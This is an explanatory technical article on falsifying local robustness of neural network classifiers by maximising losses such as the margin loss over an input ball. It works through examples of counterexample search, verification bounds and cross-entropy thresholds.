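# Falsifying local robustness by maximising a loss over an input ball

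## Local robustness and what it means to falsify it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as labelling a dashboard image "red light" or "green light". It is locally robust at a particular input if no small change to that input moves the output outside a stated set of acceptable outputs. In most work, this means that the label stays the same. Neural networks often lack local robustness. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard image whose label switches from red light to green when a single pixel turns green, though the example is arguably artificial, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang acknowledge. Falsifying local robustness at an input means finding an allowed change that moves the output outside the acceptable set. The usual method is to choose a loss, a function that grows as the output gets worse, and maximise it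 over all the changes that the property allows.

### Logits, softmax and a small example

A classifier is a function f that takes n numbers and returns m scores, one per class. A neural network computes the scores in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. One common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's raw scores are called logits, and the label is the class with the largest logit.

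Softmax turns logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j)

Practitioners read pᵢ as the probability the network assigns to class i. Because the exponential function is increasing, the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, so either can be used to choose the label.

One example is small enough to check by hand. The input is a single number x between −1 and 1, and there are three classes, with logits z₀ = 1, z₁ = 0.9x and z₂ = −1.2x. The input of interest is x = 0, whose correct class is 0.

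| x | z₀, z₁, z₂ | p₀, p₁, p₂ | label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1, −0.9, 1.2 | 0.42, 0.06, 0.52 | 2 |
| −0.8 | 1, −0.72, 0.96 | 0.47, 0.08, 0.45 | 0 |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0.9, −1.2 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0 |

The network never predicts class 1 on this interval, because 0.9x never exceeds 0.9. It predicts class 2 when −1.2x exceeds 1, that is, when x is below −5/6 (about −0.833). On the rest of the interval, including x = 0, it predicts the correct label.

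### The ball

To define a "small change", we need a way to measure distance. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change in any one coordinate. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input x₀ contains every input within distance ε of x₀. This ball is round under ℓ2 and a cube under ℓ∞, and the two differ greatly in high dimensions. For example, images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so the corners of an ℓ∞ ball are √784 = 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of an ℓ2 ball of the same radius. For images, pixel values must usually also stay between 0 and 1. In the one-number example, both balls of radius 1 around 0 are the interval from −1 to 1.

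The choice of ball is partly a matter of convenience. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, call the usual neighbourhoods somewhat arbitrary and conservative. Researchers keep them small because human observers agree that everything inside has the same class, whereas the real region of constant class is presumably larger and irregular in shape. They add that nobody can list all the inputs around which a classifier should keep its prediction constant. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, illustrate this second problem with an MNIST test image that lies much further from its nearest training image than an adversarial example does. Proofs about balls around the training images, however many, would hardly ever cover such a test image. Both a robustness result and a falsification therefore apply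 only to one input and its near surroundings.

### The property and its negation

Write S for the safe set, the outputs that the property allows. Local robustness at x₀ is then the statement:

for every x in the ball around x₀, f(x) is in S.

Its negation is:

there is an x in the ball around x₀ for which f(x) is not in S.

Any x that makes the second statement true is a counterexample, or falsifying input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives both statements and notes that verification tools work on the second by searching for a counterexample, and that proving none exists proves the first.

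For a property about labels, S contains the outputs in which the logit of a named class y is the largest. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) subtracts the logit of each other class from the logit of y and calls the network robust if the smallest difference stays above zero over the whole ball. This definition counts a tie as a failure, while others allow ties. The example has one tie, at x = −5/6, where classes 0 and 2 both score 1. If ties are allowed, the counterexamples are the inputs from −1 up to but not including −5/6, so the network is not robust on the ball of radius 1. It is robust on the ball of radius 0.8 around the same centre. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the term maximal safe radius for the distance at which the network stops being robust, here 5/6.

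A safe set need not be defined by labels. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) compare "classification robustness", which requires the label to hold, with "standard robustness", which requires the output vector to move by no more than some δ. In the example, the logit of class 2 rises from 0 to 0.96 between x = 0 and x = −0.8. With δ = 0.5, x = −0.8 is a counterexample to standard robustness, although the label there is still correct. One of their trained networks for classifying pictures of clothing provably met their standard-robustness limit on 100% of the test images and classification robustness on 34%. A claim to have falsified "robustness" is therefore ambiguous unless it's clear which safe set the output left.

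### Which label the property names

Even in a property about labels, y can be either the true class of x₀ or the class the network predicts for x₀. The two choices give the same counterexamples when the network classifies x₀ correctly, but otherwise they can disagree on every input about whether it is a counterexample. Suppose the true class at x = 0 in the example were 2. If y is the network's prediction (class 0), the counterexamples are still the inputs below −5/6. If y is the true class, the network is right only on those inputs, and every input above −5/6 is a counterexample, including the centre itself.

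Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare with the new prediction: the old prediction ("prediction change"), the true class of the original input ("corrupted instance") or the true class of the changed input ("error region"). They prefer the third because only it guarantees that the network is wrong about the changed input. All three coincide if the network is right at the centre and the true class does not vary within the ball. These conditions are reasonable for small changes to images, but they fail for the rules that the paper studies in detail, which answer yes to a string of bits when certain bits are all 1. Flipping one of those bits can change the true class as well as the prediction, and the definitions then give significantly different figures for robustness. The third definition is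 hard to use in practice because true labels for the changed inputs are usually unavailable, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out.

That leaves the first two, and recent papers use both. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses the network's own answer as the reference, while the *Stress-Testing* benchmark uses the correct class. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define local robustness with the true label but the maximal safe radius with the network's own. Casadio and colleagues argue for the network's own answer, at least in training. With the true label, a network that gives the same answer everywhere around an input it misclassifies is still penalised, so a term meant to reward robustness also rewards accuracy. But a consistent wrong answer is of little use to someone who relies on the classifier, and the usual measure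 of robust accuracy counts it as a failure. Most testing avoids the dispute by attacking only inputs that the network already classifies correctly, where the two labels are the same.

### Counterexamples and adversarial examples

Machine-learning researchers call a slightly changed input that a network misclassifies an adversarial example. For local robustness, an adversarial example is the same thing as a counterexample if both terms refer to the same ball and to the label that the property names. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define an adversarial example as a point in the ball whose class differs from y, which is exactly the condition for violating local robustness. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, treats adversarial attacks as falsifiers of local robustness, meaning programs that search for counterexamples. The term "adversarial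 example" is also used more broadly. Ian Goodfellow (2018), who says he coined it, notes that it has no standard definition and quotes one that covers any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, however far it lies from a reference input.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that they found by optimisation. Given an image x and a wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r, in ℓ2 length, such that the network assigned x + r to l while all pixels stayed between 0 and 1. The exact problem is hard, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for class l, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest successful change. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a visually close image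 that the network got wrong. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) later wrote this search as a formal verification problem, with the network as the system, the attacker as its environment and robustness as the specification. A falsifying input must be admissible, lie close enough to x, and change the network's behaviour by at least a stated amount. An optimiser can then minimise the distance, as Szegedy and colleagues did, or fix the distance and maximise the loss. In the example, minimising the distance leads towards −5/6, where the label is about to change, and maximising the loss, taken as the lead of class 2 over class 0, leads to −1.

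Shriver and colleagues extend the identity to properties that don't involve labels. One example is DroNet, a network that steers a small drone by predicting a steering angle and a probability of collision from camera images. The property requires the angle to stay between −5 and 5 degrees whenever the collision probability is at most 0.1. An ordinary attack tries to change a label, so it can't be applied directly. Their method negates the property and splits the negation into two cases, one for angles above 5 degrees and one for angles below −5. For each case, it attaches extra layers that read DroNet's inputs and outputs and return two scores. The second score is at least as high as the first exactly when the property fails in that way, so an attack that changes the "class" of the extended network finds a counterexample for DroNet.

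### What a search can settle

A single counterexample refutes a "for every" statement, and anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it once. When two tools disagree about an instance in the yearly competition for verification tools, the organisers accept a claimed violation exactly if the tool supplies a valid counterexample (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). They compute the network's output on that input themselves and ignore the output the tool reports. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) states the verification problem for a "theoretical" network that computes with exact real numbers, which no deployed network does. A counterexample confirmed by running the actual software shows a violation in that software, even though its arithmetic is not exact.

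Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. In the example, counterexamples fill one twelfth of the interval, so ten uniformly random points all miss them with probability of about 0.42. Random points do far worse in high dimensions. Casadio and colleagues found that random samples satisfied two of their robustness properties in 100% and more than 98% of cases, although on their ordinarily trained networks a verifier could prove classification robustness for at most 1.5% of the test images. This gap overstates what the sampling missed, because an image without a proof may still be robust. Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise strong enough to make MNIST digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while optimised changes about one sixteenth as large left none correctly classified.

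Optimisation is a better way to search for a counterexample, but it can still miss one. Goodfellow and Papernot warn that a model which withstands the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that needs little computation, may fail against an attack that needs more. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

Showing that no counterexample exists requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove it. A verifier is sound if its proofs are always right, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed and sometimes answer "unknown". A falsifier is sound if the counterexamples it reports are real. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes its algorithm as sound but incomplete, so failing to find a counterexample does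 not prove that none exists. Falsifiers are still widely used because proofs take a lot of computation. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), checking that an image keeps its label throughout an ℓ∞ ball is computationally intractable in general.

A network's true robust accuracy on a test set is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly and for which no counterexample exists. As *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) puts it, if an attack succeeds on a fraction E of the inputs, at most 1 − E can be robust, and the share for which a verifier finds a proof is a lower bound. Suppose that a network classifies all of 100 test images correctly, an attack breaks 30 and a verifier proves 50 robust. The true robust accuracy is then between 50% and 70%, and 20 images remain undecided. Stronger attacks and verifiers can only narrow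 this range. If the lower bound ever exceeds the upper bound, one of the programs has a bug. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) checks its proofs this way and finds that accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, was above the proven accuracy at every radius tested.

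## How an output requirement becomes a loss to maximise

An input either is a counterexample or isn't, but a gradient-based search needs a number that rises as the input gets closer to being a counterexample. The maximum of that number over the ball should also determine whether the property fails. For properties about labels, one simple function meets both conditions.

### The margin loss

Suppose the property names class y. The margin loss at an input x is the largest logit of any other class minus the logit of y:

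m(x) = max over j ≠ y of (zⱼ(x) − z_y(x))

In the one-number example, with y = 0, m(x) is the larger of 0.9x − 1 and −1.2x − 1. It is −1 at the centre, −0.04 at x = −0.8 and 0.2 at x = −1.

Suppose first that the property allows ties. An input x in the ball is then a counterexample exactly when some other logit exceeds the logit of y, that is, when m(x) > 0. The ball is closed and bounded and the logits are continuous functions of the input, so m reaches a largest value M at some input x* in the ball. If M > 0, x* is a counterexample and robustness fails. Conversely, if robustness fails, the ball contains a counterexample x, and M ≥ m(x) > 0. Robustness therefore fails exactly when M > 0.

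If a tie counts as a failure, the same proof works with ≥ in place of >. The two conventions give different results only when M is exactly 0, as it is for the ball of radius 5/6 in the example. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, treat a tie as a successful attack. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, use a strict inequality both for an adversarial point and for the condition that a verifier must prove, so a ball whose worst input is a tie contains no adversarial point but also fails the verifier's condition.

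Only the sign of M matters for the property. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies the margin by ten but doesn't change any predicted label, so margins of 0.2 in one network and 2 in another don't show that the second is less robust.

The 0-1 loss is a more obvious candidate. It equals 1 at a counterexample and 0 everywhere else, so its maximum over the ball is 1 exactly when robustness fails, which makes it just as exact a test. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) first writes the search for a counterexample as the maximisation of this yes-or-no indicator, then replaces the indicator in order to use gradients. In the example, the 0-1 loss is 1 below −5/6 and 0 from there to 1. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. An optimiser at x = −0.8 is very close to a counterexample, but the zero slope doesn't indicate which way to move. The margin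 loss has slope −1.2 there, so lowering x raises the loss.

A function that stands in for the 0-1 loss in this way is called a surrogate loss. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the correct class, is another, but with three or more classes no single threshold on it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

### One search per wrong class

The margin loss is already a maximum, taken over the wrong classes. Each term in it is a targeted loss, Tⱼ(x) = zⱼ(x) − z_y(x), which is positive when class j beats class y. Finding M therefore means taking two maxima, one over classes and one over inputs, and the order makes no difference:

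max over x of (max over j of Tⱼ(x)) = max over j of (max over x of Tⱼ(x))

The two sides are equal because both give the largest value in a table with a row for every input in the ball, a column for every wrong class, and Tⱼ(x) in each cell. The left side takes the largest value in each row and then the largest of those, while the right side does the same by column.

In the example, T₁ has a maximum of −0.1 at x = 1, and T₂ has a maximum of 0.2 at x = −1. The larger maximum is M = 0.2, from class 2. So the search over the margin loss can be split into one search per wrong class, and robustness fails exactly when at least one of the separate maxima is positive.

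The equation holds for exact maxima, but a gradient search may do better on one side than on the other. The margin loss follows whichever wrong class has the highest score at the current input. For x above 0 that is class 1, so a search that starts at x = 0.1 climbs to x = 1 and stops there with a loss of −0.1, finding no counterexample. A search on T₂ from the same start moves left until it reaches x = −1. Searching separately for each wrong class, as the MultiTargeted attack does, takes nine searches for a ten-class problem and 999 for a thousand classes. The equation also implies that the untargeted maximum is at least as large as every targeted maximum, which helps explain a remark by Dreossi and colleagues that untargeted adversarial examples are easier to find than targeted ones.

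### Safe sets with several inequalities

More generally, the safe set can be the set of outputs v that satisfy a list of inequalities g₁(v) ≤ 0, …, g_k(v) ≤ 0. The violation score of an input x is the largest gᵢ(f(x)), which is positive exactly when at least one inequality fails. By the same proof as for the margin loss, the maximum of the score over the ball is positive exactly when the property fails. The margin loss is the special case with gⱼ = zⱼ − z_y.

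Adding the numbers instead of taking the largest would give wrong answers. If one inequality holds with a value of −5 and another fails by 0.2, the sum is −4.8, which is negative even though the second inequality fails.

Requirements that combine conditions follow two rules:

- The violation score of "A and B" is the maximum of the two scores, because one failure is enough.
- The violation score of "A or B" is the minimum, because both must fail.

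Many papers use the opposite sign, a degree of satisfaction that is positive when the requirement holds. "And" then becomes the minimum and "or" the maximum. For example, *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) expresses standard robustness in a logic originally meant for signals that change over time. The degree of satisfaction is then the allowed movement δ minus the distance that the output has moved.

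ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, illustrates both rules. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified 45 networks from a prototype of the system. The networks take in the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and choose among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. Two of the requirements they proved are that the network always advises clear of conflict when the intruder is far enough away, and never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Shriver and colleagues note that all ten standard ACAS Xu properties limit each input to an interval. The allowed inputs therefore form a box, which a search can use as it would use a ball around one input.

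Let s(a) be the score of advisory a, with the lowest score winning (if the highest wins, the signs are reversed). "Always clear of conflict" means that s(clear) is at most the score of each of the other four advisories. These conditions are joined by "and", so the violation score is the maximum of s(clear) − s(a) over the other advisories a, which is the margin loss with signs reversed. "Never clear of conflict" means that at least one other advisory scores no higher than clear of conflict. These conditions are joined by "or", so the violation score is the minimum of s(a) − s(clear). Suppose clear of conflict scores 0.2 and the other four score 0.5, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. The differences are 0.3, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, so the minimum is 0.1 and the requirement fails because clear of conflict beats every alternative. If the score of the second alternative, strong left, dropped to 0.1, the minimum would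 be −0.1 and the requirement would hold.

A requirement whose parts are joined by "or" cannot be split into separate searches, because its loss is a minimum over the parts, and the order of a maximum and a minimum cannot be swapped as the order of two maxima can. Suppose that in the one-number example at least one of z₁ and z₂ must be no more than 0.5. The two violations are 0.9x − 0.5 and −1.2x − 0.5. Maximised separately, they reach 0.4 at x = 1 and 0.7 at x = −1. But no single x makes both positive, because z₁ and z₂ always have opposite signs or are both zero. The maximum of the minimum is −0.5, at x = 0, so the requirement holds throughout the ball. Searching for a violation of "never clear of conflict" one advisory at a time could therefore succeed four times without finding a counterexample.

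### Smallest change or largest loss

The losses described so far suit the fixed-ball search, which Dreossi and colleagues compare with the closest-input search of Szegedy and colleagues. Dreossi and colleagues give adversarial training as an example of the fixed-ball search, because it trains a network on the worst inputs found in each ball.

M(ε), the largest margin loss over the ball of radius ε, links the closest-input and fixed-ball versions. A larger ball contains every smaller ball around the same centre, so M(ε) never falls as ε grows. If the network is correct at the centre, M(ε) starts below zero and can cross zero only once. The radius where it crosses is the maximal safe radius, also called the critical radius. In the example, M(ε) = 1.2ε − 1, which crosses zero at ε = 5/6. The closest-input version searches for the critical radius directly, while the fixed-ball version only tests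 whether it is smaller than the chosen ε.

Repeated fixed-ball searches can also find the critical radius by bisection. In the example, M is −0.4 at radius 0.5, −0.1 at radius 0.75 and 0.05 at radius 0.875, so three exact searches place the critical radius between 0.75 and 0.875. Real searches aren't exact, and if one misses a counterexample, later steps can't correct the error because they look only at larger radii. A counterexample at distance d shows that the critical radius is at most d, whichever version found it. Neither version gives a lower bound, because a real search can miss closer counterexamples.

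If the property allows ties, there is no closest counterexample. The inputs −0.84, −0.834 and −0.8334 are counterexamples, each closer than the last, but they approach an input that gives a tie. This hardly matters in practice, because a search can stop slightly beyond the boundary.

To approximate the closest input, Szegedy and colleagues minimised the weighted sum

c · |r| + (loss of the network at x + r for class l)

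where r is the change to the image, l the target class and c the weight. The paper describes its search over c as one for the smallest value at which the network assigns class l. Since c multiplies the size of the change, the largest c that still succeeds gives the smallest change, so the description probably has the direction reversed.

In the example, suppose the target is class 2 and the loss is −log p₂. With c = 1, the minimum is at about x = −0.28, where the label is still 0. With c = 0.65, it is at about −0.98, where the label is 2 but the change is larger than necessary. With c ≈ 0.72, it is at the boundary, −5/6. The method is exact here because the loss is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Szegedy and colleagues point out that networks are not convex in general, so for them the method only approximates the closest input with the target label and may return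 one further away.

A second drawback of the penalty is that it must be weighted against the loss. Zhang and colleagues use two weights, one for distance and one for the loss, but only their ratio matters. A badly chosen ratio can make the optimiser reduce one term and neglect the other. Fischer and colleagues describe this problem for a loss that sums two terms, the amount by which the input leaves the ball and the amount by which the output misses its goal. The terms differ in size, and gradient methods greedily reduce just one of them. Fischer and colleagues therefore take the ball out of the loss and enforce it by projection, which moves any input that has left the ball to the nearest point inside. The loss then measures only the output, so there is no weight to tune.

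### Rewriting a property as a classification problem

Shriver and colleagues use a general tool, DNNF, to build the extra layers they attach to DroNet. DNNF accepts any property whose negation is an "or" of cases, where each case is an "and" of linear inequalities over the network's inputs and outputs. It builds one two-class network per case. For an ordinary label property with m classes, the negation has m − 1 cases, one per wrong class, so DNNF reproduces the split into targeted searches.

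The two-class network has three parts. The first is a layer that stretches and shifts the unit cube, in which every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, onto the box of allowed inputs. The second is the original network, extended to pass along a copy of its input beside the output so that the property can relate the two. The third is a pair of small layers. The first of these has one ReLU neuron per inequality, which outputs the amount by which the inequality fails, or 0 if it holds. The second adds these amounts to give the score of class 0 and fixes the score of class 1 at 0.

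One of DroNet's two cases is a collision probability of at most 0.1 together with a steering angle below −5 degrees. Suppose an image gives a probability of 0.3 and an angle of −2 degrees. The neurons output the amounts by which these exceed their limits, 0.2 and 3, so the scores are 3.2 and 0. If an attack lowers the first score to 0, both inequalities of the negated property hold and the modified image is a counterexample. The first score can't be negative, so a violation always appears as a tie, and the attack software has to count ties as successes. To handle strict inequalities, DNNF replaces "less than b" with "at most the largest representable number below b", which is exact for floating-point numbers but not for real numbers.

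This construction discards information about how far inside the unsafe region an input lies, because the margin of the two-class network, 0 minus the sum, is never positive. The sum can also mix units. In the DroNet case it adds degrees to probabilities, and an attack may use its steps on the angle, which contributes 3 of the sum's 3.2. Shriver and colleagues don't test whether rescaling the inequalities would help.

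They tested whether the approach finds counterexamples that verifiers miss. On 100 problems about two versions of DAVE, a network that steers a car, the verifiers found 33 violations and the falsifiers found 82, including all 33. Two of the attacks falsified all ten DroNet properties. The verifiers could not run on DroNet because it has connections that skip layers, so part of the gap reflects which networks the verifiers of the time accepted rather than how well they search. A random tester was the best falsifier on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, but found nothing on DAVE, which has 30,000. The median time to find a violation, over all benchmarks and falsifiers, was 16 seconds.

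DNNF entered the yearly verification competition in 2021 as a pure falsifier, using its own version of projected gradient descent as the attack (*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021)). Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, later applied the reduction to systems that aren't neural networks. They train a network to imitate a simulated system, use DNNF or a similar tool to falsify the network, and run the resulting input on the system itself. If the system behaves safely, the counterexample holds only for the network, so they exclude it from the search and try again.

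### Translating logic into a loss

Differentiable logics leave the network alone and translate the requirement into a formula. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, define such a logic as a syntax for writing requirements together with a function that turns each expression into a loss. DL2, by Fischer and colleagues, is an early and much-used example. Its basic rules are short:

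- The loss of t ≤ t′ is max(t − t′, 0).
- The loss of "A and B" is the sum of the two losses.
- The loss of "A or B" is their product.

The loss is 0 exactly when the requirement holds and positive otherwise. Adding losses for "and" and multiplying them for "or" preserves this property, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are, and a product is 0 if any factor is. A strict inequality adds a constant to the loss when its two sides are equal, so that a tie counts as a violation. According to *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), the size of this constant has little influence. DL2 moves a "not" inwards until it applies to a single comparison, then replaces that comparison with its opposite.

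To find a counterexample, one minimises the loss of the negated property. In the one-number example the negation is "z₀ < z₁ or z₀ < z₂", and away from ties its DL2 loss is max(z₀ − z₁, 0) · max(z₀ − z₂, 0). This equals 1 at x = 0, about 0.07 at x = −0.8 and 0 at x = −1, so both losses give the same verdict. A search using the margin loss goes to the wrong end of the interval from any start above 0. A search using the DL2 loss does so from any start above about 0.14, and stops at x = 1 with a loss of 0.22.

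For inequalities joined by "and", DNNF's ReLU neurons compute the same sum of shortfalls that DL2 uses as its loss. For inequalities joined by "or", DL2 multiplies the losses of the alternatives, while DNNF creates a separate problem for each. Separate problems require more runs, but they prevent one case from distorting the gradient of another.

Two formulas can agree on when a requirement holds but not be equally usable in a search. Fischer and colleagues compare DL2 with an older translation from fuzzy logic, in which truth is a number between 0 and 1. For the requirement that two numbers both equal 1, the older translation gives max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0). This is flat at the point (0.2, 0.2), so an optimiser that starts there never moves. DL2 gives |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, whose gradient at the same point leads the optimiser to increase both numbers. DL2's loss is also flat, at 0, wherever the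 requirement holds, whereas the signed values in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* continue past zero. DL2's flat region matters little for falsification, since the search can stop at the first counterexample.

### Different definitions of robustness, different losses

A loss derived from one definition of robustness may give no information about another. Casadio and colleagues study two definitions besides classification robustness and standard robustness. The table gives a violation score for each of the four, where f(x) is the network's output, x₀ is the centre of the input ball and p_y is the probability of the correct class.

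| Definition | Requirement throughout the ball | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the correct class has the largest score | margin loss |
| Strong classification robustness | p_y stays above η | η − p_y(x) |
| Standard robustness | the output moves by at most δ | distance from f(x₀) to f(x), minus δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | the output moves by at most L times as far as the input | distance from f(x₀) to f(x), minus L times the distance from x₀ to x |

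Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because the input moves by at most ε. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, since no other class can then have a larger probability. The converse fails. In the one-number example with η = 0.52, the input x = −0.8 violates the strong version because p₀ is 0.47 there, but the network still classifies it correctly. A search that maximises η − p_y can therefore return inputs that aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, so the predicted label of each one needs checking.

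A search for the largest output movement can miss an input that changes the label. An output can move far without changing the label, as at x = −0.8 in the one-number example, while a much smaller movement can change it. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a blurry handwritten digit that a network labels 7 with 51% confidence. If a small change to the image lowers the confidence to 49%, the label flips to 9, but if a change raises it to 91%, the label stays 7. The search would choose the input with 91% confidence, even though only the other one changes the label.

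Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained small networks on pictures of clothing and traffic signs, adding a DL2 loss for one definition of robustness at a time, then attacked each network with projected gradient descent using the various definitions. Training for strong classification robustness did not help against attacks on standard robustness, or vice versa. Lipschitz training helped against attacks on both its own definition and standard robustness, as the implication would suggest.

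There is much less evidence on whether strong classification robustness implies ordinary classification robustness. Casadio and colleagues report that training for the strong version raised the share of images with proven classification robustness from 1.5% to 2.0% on clothing and from 0.5% to 1.0% on traffic signs. They used 200 test images, so each gain is a single image. The implication also requires outputs that are probabilities. The networks had no softmax layer, because the verifier could not handle one, and their raw scores were limited only to the range from −100 to 100, so one class could score above 0.52 while another scored higher.

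Casadio and colleagues list classification robustness as the only definition with no loss function. They say this is because argmax, which picks the largest score, is not differentiable. But the margin loss expresses the same requirement without argmax, so the obstacle is how the requirement is written. Fischer and colleagues also avoid argmax in DL2's query language, where "the class is y" stands for a list of inequalities requiring every other class to have a smaller probability than y. Lacking a loss for classification robustness, Casadio and colleagues imitated it by adding perturbed copies of the images to the training data, and the small networks trained this way did worse under attack than the ordinary baseline. That result shows the weakness of training on perturbed copies, but not how a network trained on the margin loss would have done.

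## What a high cross-entropy or divergence proves about the label

Many attacks maximise cross-entropy or a divergence instead of the margin loss. Cross-entropy is the loss that most classifiers are trained on, and a divergence measures how far the output has moved from the output at the centre of the ball. Both tend to rise as the correct class loses probability, but a high value of either doesn't always mean that the predicted label is wrong.

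### Two thresholds for cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is −log p_y, with a natural logarithm. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, write it in terms of the logits:

cross-entropy = −z_y + log(sum of exp(zᵢ) over all classes i)

Moving z_y inside the logarithm gives

cross-entropy = log(1 + sum over j ≠ y of exp(zⱼ − z_y))

With C classes, the sum has C − 1 terms, all positive. The exponents are the targeted losses, and the largest of them is the margin loss m. So one term equals e^m, no term exceeds it, and

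log(1 + e^m) ≤ cross-entropy ≤ log(1 + (C − 1)e^m)

If the label is right, m is at most 0 and the right-hand side is at most log C, so a cross-entropy above log C means the label is wrong. If the label is wrong, m is positive and the left-hand side is above log 2, so a cross-entropy below log 2 means the label is right. Between log 2 and log C, the label can be right or wrong. In terms of probabilities, a class with probability above 1/2 is always the predicted class, and a class with probability below 1/C never is.

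Neither threshold, log 2 or log C, can be tightened. With ten classes, log C is 2.30. If the correct class has probability 0.11, one other class has 0.09 and the remaining eight have 0.10 each, the label is right and the cross-entropy is 2.21. If the correct class has 0.49 and another has 0.51, the label is wrong and the cross-entropy is 0.71, just above log 2 (0.69). Between the thresholds, the cross-entropy doesn't determine whether the label is right. This range is empty for two classes and grows with C. Its upper end is 1.10 for three classes and 6.91 for a thousand.

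In the one-number example, C is 3, so the range runs from 0.693 to 1.099. The label is right at x = 1, where the cross-entropy is 0.701, and wrong at x = −0.84, where it is 0.780. The largest cross-entropy in the ball of radius 1 is 0.863, at x = −1. This is too low to prove a violation by itself, so any search over this ball also has to check the label.

### An attacker who maximises an upper bound

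Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the input with the highest cross-entropy need not be a counterexample, even when one exists. If it always were in such cases, the thresholds would hardly matter, because checking the label takes little compute.

"Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game", by Robey and colleagues, starts from the usual reason for training on cross-entropy, which is that it is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. (With natural logarithms it first has to be divided by log 2, since a wrong label can have a cross-entropy as low as 0.7.) Minimising an upper bound also limits the error. If the average bound falls to 0.1, the network misclassifies at most 10% of the inputs. An attacker who maximises the same bound has no such guarantee, because the bound can rise while the error stays at 0.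 Robey and colleagues conclude that the defender should use cross-entropy and the attacker should use the margin loss. The game is then non-zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain isn't the other's loss.

They write that the bound can be "arbitrarily large" while the label is still right. For a fixed number of classes C, this is too strong, because cross-entropy never exceeds log C when the label is right. Their first example avoids this limit by letting the number of classes grow. In it, they compare two outputs like the ten-class pair above and note that an attacker who maximises cross-entropy will prefer the one with the right label.

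Their second example is a complete classifier with two input numbers and three classes, whose logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The centre is (0, −1), where the logits are 1, 0 and 0 and the first class is correct. The ball has ℓ2 radius 0.8. Two inputs in it matter:

| input | logits | label | cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | right | 0.970 |
| (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | wrong | 0.920 |

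The first input maximises cross-entropy over the whole ball, and the second maximises the margin loss. So an attacker who exactly maximises cross-entropy finds no counterexample, even though one exists.

This happens because the gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted average of the gradients of the targeted losses, in which each wrong class's weight is proportional to its probability. Here, lowering x₁ favours the second class and raising it favours the third, and these effects cancel exactly at x₁ = 0. The search therefore uses its whole perturbation budget to lower the correct logit. Maximising the margin loss would instead favour one of the two wrong classes.

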